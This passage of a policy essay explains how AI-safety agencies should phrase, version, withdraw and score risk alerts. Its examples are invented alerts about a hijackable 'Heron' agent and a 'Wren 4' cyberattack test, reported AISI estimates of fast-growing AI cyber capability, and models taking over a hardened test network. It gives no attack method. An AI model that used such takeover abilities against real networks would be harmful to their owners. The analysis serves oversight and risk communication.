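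Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest asking each member to write down a probability estimate before the discussion. An AI agency could do this in ten minutes and use the spread of estimates to help set the published range.

The way the agency presents the number also affects how people react. People see a 10% chance of dying as worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so the IPCC's note suggests giving both. An alert about a 17% chance that an agent has a flaw should therefore also state that the agent probably doesn't have it.

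### Rewriting a vague alert

Suppose the agent that outsiders might be able to control is called Heron, and the agency publishes this notice:

> The Institute is aware of potentially serious security concerns with the Heron AI agent. Initial testing indicates that malicious actors may be able to manipulate Heron in some circumstances. The overall risk appears low, but some users may be affected. Users should remain vigilant and follow best practice. The Institute will provide more information in due course.

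Nothing in it is false, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide anything. A better version would be:

> If your organisation uses Heron 2.1, limit it today to the files and accounts it needs, and check its logs since 3 May for connections you don't recognise. You do not need to stop using it. On 6 May, a test found signs of a flaw that would let outsiders take control of Heron 2.1. We have not confirmed the flaw, and we know of no attacks that use it. We estimate a 17% chance (about one in six) that the flaw is real, with a plausible range of 11% to 41%, so Heron 2.1 probably does not have it. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have run only one test, which also flags about one in five safe agents. We have not tested earlier versions. We will publish the result of a second test by 5 p.m. on 11 May.

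The new version begins with the advice because many people will read no further. The old advice to "remain vigilant" gave users nothing to do, but a security team can check logs and know when it has finished. The sentence about continuing to use Heron should keep some frightened readers from switching it off when the evidence does not yet justify doing so.

The revised alert names "Heron 2.1" instead of "the Heron AI agent", and readers can tell from the first line whether it concerns them. The original phrase, "some users", could have meant anyone. The agency also says that it hasn't tested earlier versions, so readers shouldn't assume that going back to one is safe.

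The revised alert describes a specific flaw that would let outsiders take control, instead of referring to "potentially serious security concerns" and "manipulation". The original also used "may" and "possible", which could describe a chance of 1% or 60%. "The overall risk appears low" could mean that the danger is improbable or that it would do little harm. The agency now gives the probability of one defined event and leaves out "highly unlikely" because readers interpret such phrases very differently.

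The alert gives a range because the officials disagree about how common the flaw is. If 3% of similar agents have it, an agent that tests positive has an 11% chance of being dangerous, and if 15% do, the chance is 41%. The confidence rating has its own sentence, as ICD 203 requires, and comes with a reason.

The alert now gives a time and date instead of "in due course", so a company can plan to keep the restrictions for five days and will notice if the agency misses its deadline.

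### Rewriting "no evidence of danger"

The phrase "no evidence" can describe the result of a thorough search or of hardly any search. A negative result on Heron's first test would have reduced the chance of danger from 5% to 1.3%. If the test had caught only 30% of dangerous agents instead of 80%, a negative result would have reduced the chance only to 4.4%. The agency could have written "we found no evidence of danger" in both cases, even though the weaker test would have provided little evidence of safety.

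Suppose an agency tests another invented model, Wren 4, and announces:

> The Institute has tested Wren 4 and found no evidence that it poses a cyber risk. Organisations can continue to use it with confidence.

A company might read this as proof of safety and relax its security, much as the officials' reassurance in L'Aquila led some families to stay indoors. The agency could write instead:

> Wren 4 did not complete a cyberattack in our first tests, but organisations should keep their usual security measures in place. Between 2 and 6 June, Wren 4 made 60 attempts to take over one simulated company network and failed every time. Its true success rate on that network could still be as high as about 6%. We do not know how well it can write convincing scam e-mails or find new software flaws, because we did not test either. We estimate a 15% chance that a skilled attacker could use Wren 4 to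 take over the network of a small, poorly defended company. We have low confidence in this estimate because we spent only five days trying to bring out the model's full ability. We will publish further results by 30 June.

The agency has replaced "no evidence" with the number of attempts, so readers can see how thoroughly it tested. The 6% figure shows how likely an attack on that network could still be to succeed after 60 failures. The 15% estimate accounts for what the test could not measure, such as a skilled attacker with better tools and more time.

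"Cyber risk" was too broad, because the agency had tested only one kind of attack. The agency now lists two abilities it did not test and says it doesn't know whether the AI has them. Giving each a 50% probability would be a mistake. The IPCC's note forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, since readers would think someone had weighed the evidence and found it balanced.

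The agency has also removed "with confidence", a phrase about how organisations should feel about the model. Organisations can still use Wren 4, but following the new advice protects them if the tests missed something. It requires nothing extra from them because the security measures are already in place.

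## Updating, correcting and withdrawing an alert

The Heron alert ended with a promise to publish the result of a second test by 5 p.m. on 11 May. The case for publishing early depends on promises like this. The agency estimated that Heron probably had no flaw, so its users were probably paying for unnecessary precautions. Those precautions cost £0.5m a day, and the advice was expected to avert £17.4m of harm, all of it in the first 20 days. If the agency forgot about the notice and users kept following it, their spending would exceed the expected benefit by the 35th day.

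Reviewing the alert also makes it more valuable. In the earlier calculation, being ready to withdraw the advice after a negative second test raised the expected benefit from £7.4m to £10.0m.

### What to settle before publishing

The review date should depend on the work still to be done. The agency chose 11 May because it expected to finish the second test by then. For an assessment of a model's capabilities, the release of a new version is often a better trigger for review than a set date.

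An expiry rule sets what happens to an alert if the agency misses its review deadline, and it should depend on what the agency has asked people to do. Limiting an agent's access costs little, so advice to do so can stay in force, with a note at the top that the review is late. Suspending the agent would cost users £10m a day in the same example, so a request to suspend it should lapse unless the agency renews it and gives reasons. The agency should keep the notice online and explain that the request lapsed because nobody finished the review. Otherwise readers may think the agency found the agent safe.

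The agency should also state which finding would end the alert. A negative second test would return the probability of a flaw in Heron to 5%, below the 10% at which the advice becomes worthwhile. The alert could have said, "We will withdraw this advice if the second test does not flag Heron 2.1." Such a commitment makes it harder for officials to find new reasons for keeping an alert that they would be embarrassed to withdraw. The BSI's warning about Kaspersky was still in place nearly four years after it was issued, when the company and the agency disagreed about whether the original grounds still applied.

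Each version needs a number, and readers need to know whether it requires them to do anything. One convention, similar to that for software, is to raise the whole number when the advice changes and the decimal when only the evidence does. A log for Heron might look like this:

| Version | Reason | What changed | What users should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 6 May | First alert | 17% chance of a flaw | Limit access and check logs since 3 May |
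| 2.0, 8 May | Error | Heron 2.1 came out on 1 May, not 3 May | Check two more days of logs |
| 2.1, 11 May | New evidence | A second test also flagged Heron, raising the chance to 46% | Nothing new |
| 3.0, 20 May | Withdrawal | The developer confirmed the flaw and fixed it in Heron 2.2 | Install 2.2, then remove the limits |

A withdrawal should go to the same mailing lists and appear in the same place on the website as the original alert. If a minister announced the alert on television, a paragraph on an archive page is not enough. The withdrawal should also give its reason. In version 3.0, the danger was real and is now over, but someone who sees only "withdrawn" may remember the alert as a false alarm. People could easily make the same mistake about the vaccine pause.

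### AISI's estimate of how fast cyber ability grows

AISI has repeatedly revised its estimate of how quickly AI models are improving at cyber tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. It then calculates how long the best models' time horizon takes to double.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a November estimate of the doubling time, roughly eight months. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a February estimate of 4.7 months. A planner looking a year ahead would expect the horizon to grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

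The May post also reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had far exceeded both trends. AISI said it was too early to tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend, and it did not calculate one. This was sensible because the test could barely measure models this strong. Both succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, and only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more.

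The first two estimates covered different periods and timed tasks differently. The report's data began in early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month figure uses only data since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. The report relied on experts' guesses about how long each task would take, but by May AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks. AISI calls the change an acceleration, and it checked that no single model was responsible by leaving out each model in turn, which moved the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI did not say how much of the change came from the newer models and how much from the different period and timings.

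A later revision came from a change of method alone. The earlier tests had stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the limit to 50 million made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year. That would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months. The lower limit had understated the newer models' ability more than the older ones'.

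On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a "rapid advance" since April. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. Both models took control of it in every run they completed.

### Whether readers could tell

AISI's May post printed the old and new figures together, so its readers could see that the eight-month figure was out of date. AISI did less to help people who had read only the old figure, which the government had also given in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In December, a banner above the Zero Energy results still invited visitors to read the Trends Report. AISI had promised regular editions of that report, but its list of posts up to 26 October shows no second one. A dated line beside the old figure,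 with a link to the new one, would solve most of this problem.

The public also had to wait until May for the 4.7-month estimate, which AISI had in February. A company that set its security budget in March using the old estimate would have planned for growth at little more than half the rate AISI then believed. AISI could have posted the new number with a one-paragraph explanation and published the full analysis later.

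In the body of its report, AISI called eight months "an estimated upper bound", meaning that the true doubling time was probably shorter. The report's summary and the press release both left this out. Later figures are consistent with the full statement but make the summary and press release look wrong.

All four surprises since November have pointed towards faster progress. If an agency's estimates already reflect everything it knows, later evidence should be about as likely to lower them as to raise them. Four surprises in the same direction would then happen about one time in eight, so the pattern is only weak evidence that AISI has been too cautious. But AISI knew that its token limit made its test results understate what models could do. An agency that knows the direction of its error should adjust its best estimate, or at least publish the adjusted figure beside the measured one.

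### Revisions and errors

An agency revises a statement when new evidence or a better method changes the answer, and corrects a statement that was wrong on the evidence it already had. A later figure replaced AISI's eight-month figure, but that alone does not make the earlier one an error. The agency that tested Larch did make an error by not mentioning the reduced safeguards, because its own testers knew about them.

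Whether an agency labels a change an update or a correction affects how people judge it. If the agency describes its errors as updates, outsiders can't tell how careful it is. But officials will learn to delay revisions if critics treat every one as an admission of error. Companies that believe they have found an error can also use the formal correction procedures, but NIST's can take 120 days.

CAISI's page on its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro ends with "Released May 1, 2026, Updated May 2, 2026" and does not explain what changed. The update may have fixed a spelling mistake or changed one of the scores behind the eight-month lag. A journalist who had quoted the page on the first day would need a saved copy to find out. CAISI deserves some credit for disclosing the update, but the disclosure would have been useful if it had included a sentence describing the change.

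A group of private forecasters has been more open. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast dates for the automation of programming earlier by about a year and a half and numbered their reasons. They had switched to a new version of the time-horizon data, added three new models, and revised their estimate of the doubling time. One forecaster had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for full automation. A reader who distrusts that last judgement can discount it and keep the rest. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published another revision in a hurry, warned that it might contain modelling errors, and asked readers to report them.

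A log should also identify the figure that a new one replaces. In July 2026 AISI reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from an earlier range of six to ten months. But the Trends Report had given a gap of four to eight months, so someone comparing the two publications would see almost no change. The Trends Report's figure came from outside data on general ability, whereas the six-to-ten-month figure came from AISI's internal cyber tests.

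An agency can avoid some corrections by disclosing known faults when it first publishes a result. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position in Zero Energy than AISI intended. If a rerun with the router fixed produced a different result, AISI could publish it as a new version, and readers would already know why the result had changed.

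After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to revisit their assessments of cyber risk. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an article by the small IT firm fromIT, reports that the NCSC considers analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The same reasoning applies to the government's own publications from 2025.

### Scoring ten alerts

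An agency that keeps the old versions of its alerts can measure how good they have been. For example, if it has issued ten alerts, each with a probability that a flaw was real, and investigators have since settled every case, it can compare those probabilities with the findings.

| Alert | Stated probability | Was the flaw real? | Squared gap | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | No | 0.01 | |
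| B | 10% | No | 0.01 | |
| C | 20% | No | 0.04 | |
| D | 20% | No | 0.04 | |
| E | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | 3 days |
| F | 30% | No | 0.09 | |
| G | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 2 days too late |
| H | 50% | No | 0.25 | |
| I | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 6 days |
| J | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 12 days |

Six of the ten alerts were false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 60%. This is in line with the agency's own probabilities, which implied between six and seven false alarms.

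The hit rate is the share of real dangers that the agency warned about in time. Alert G came two days after the first attack, so it counts as a miss. Suppose the agency also failed to warn about a fifth real danger. The hit rate is then three out of five, also 60%. The three timely alerts had an average lead time of seven days.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the flaw was real and 0 if not. The squared gaps in the table add up to 1.77, so the score for the ten flaws is 0.177. Lower scores are better, and stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25. An agency that had called all ten flaws certain would have had the same false alarm ratio but a Brier score of 0.6, because the Brier score penalizes overconfidence.

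Ten alerts are too few for a firm judgement. Even if the agency's probabilities were exactly right, luck could produce a score between about 0.08 and 0.30. Scores from different agencies may not be comparable either. If only 5% of the suspected flaws an agency considers are real, it can say "5%" every time and score 0.0475 without investigating any of them.

The Brier score also leaves out dangers for which the agency issued no alert. To include them, the agency would have to record a probability whenever it considered an alert and decided against it. It could keep these estimates confidential and publish only a hash of the file, so that it could later prove it hadn't changed them.

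Many official expectations are too vague to score. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said nobody had expected a model to pass until the following year. If AISI had published a 20% chance of success by the end of 2026, the squared error of that forecast would have been 0.64. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's newer view that there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. Nobody can score that statement either, because it gives no probability or date.

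### Alerts that prevent the harm they predict

If people follow an alert, the harm may never happen, and the alert can then look like a mistake. Suppose an agency issues ten alerts, each giving a 60% chance of an attack within a month if nobody acts. People follow the advice, which cuts the chance to 20%, so about two attacks happen instead of six. The expected Brier score for the original 60% forecasts is 0.32, which is worse than if the agency had said 50% every time. The expected score would have been 0.24 if everyone had ignored the alerts, so the agency scores worse because its advice worked.

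The best approach is to score an alert on something its advice can't change. Limiting Heron's access doesn't affect whether Heron has a flaw, so investigators can still determine whether it does. The test can often be the finding that the agency said in advance would end the alert.

An agency can't judge a forecast of attacks simply by checking whether they happened, because their frequency depends on how people respond. The agency could state two probabilities, one if nobody acts and another if most people follow the advice, and later score the one that matches what people did. It could also look for failed attacks. If attackers tried to exploit the flaw described in the alert on systems that had already blocked it, or on decoys set up to attract them, the danger was real. Comparing organisations that followed the advice with those that ignored it is less reliable, because the ones that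 ignored it may have had weaker security anyway.

Officials can excuse any false alarm by claiming that the alert prevented a disaster. They should therefore state in the alert what evidence they would expect to find if an attack had been prevented. If they then find no attempted attacks in the logs or on decoy systems, they should normally record a false alarm. An alert can also cause the attack it predicts by revealing to criminals where to look. The agency's hit rate would then improve even though the alert had made people less safe.

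### Who should keep the score

The agency should keep the log because it has the records and understands the tests. But it should not grade its own alerts, because too much depends on judgement. Its staff could count alert G as a hit, or explain a false alarm as successful prevention. A government auditor with security clearance could read the unpublished estimates and check that none are missing, but auditing a few alerts every couple of years would not help people decide whether to trust the next one.

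The UK already has an outside reviewer for official figures, the Office for Statistics Regulation. It is part of the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament, not to ministers. The Office checks official statistics against a published code that requires producers to be open about revisions and errors, and it can take away a statistic's accreditation. In 2014, the Authority removed the approved status of police-recorded crime figures in England and Wales because of doubts about how forces recorded crimes.

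The UK Statistics Authority relies mainly on publicity to enforce its code. In 2017 its chair publicly rebuked Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, for misusing a figure on Britain's payments to the EU, and Johnson rejected the criticism. The Authority is not equipped to rerun a hacking test or decide whether a flaw was real, and AISI's test results do not clearly count as official statistics. But organisations outside the official system can adopt the code voluntarily. If AISI did so, it would publicly commit to explaining its revisions, and the Authority would have a standard to hold it to. Someone with technical expertise and access to the confidential log would still have to determine the outcome of each alert.
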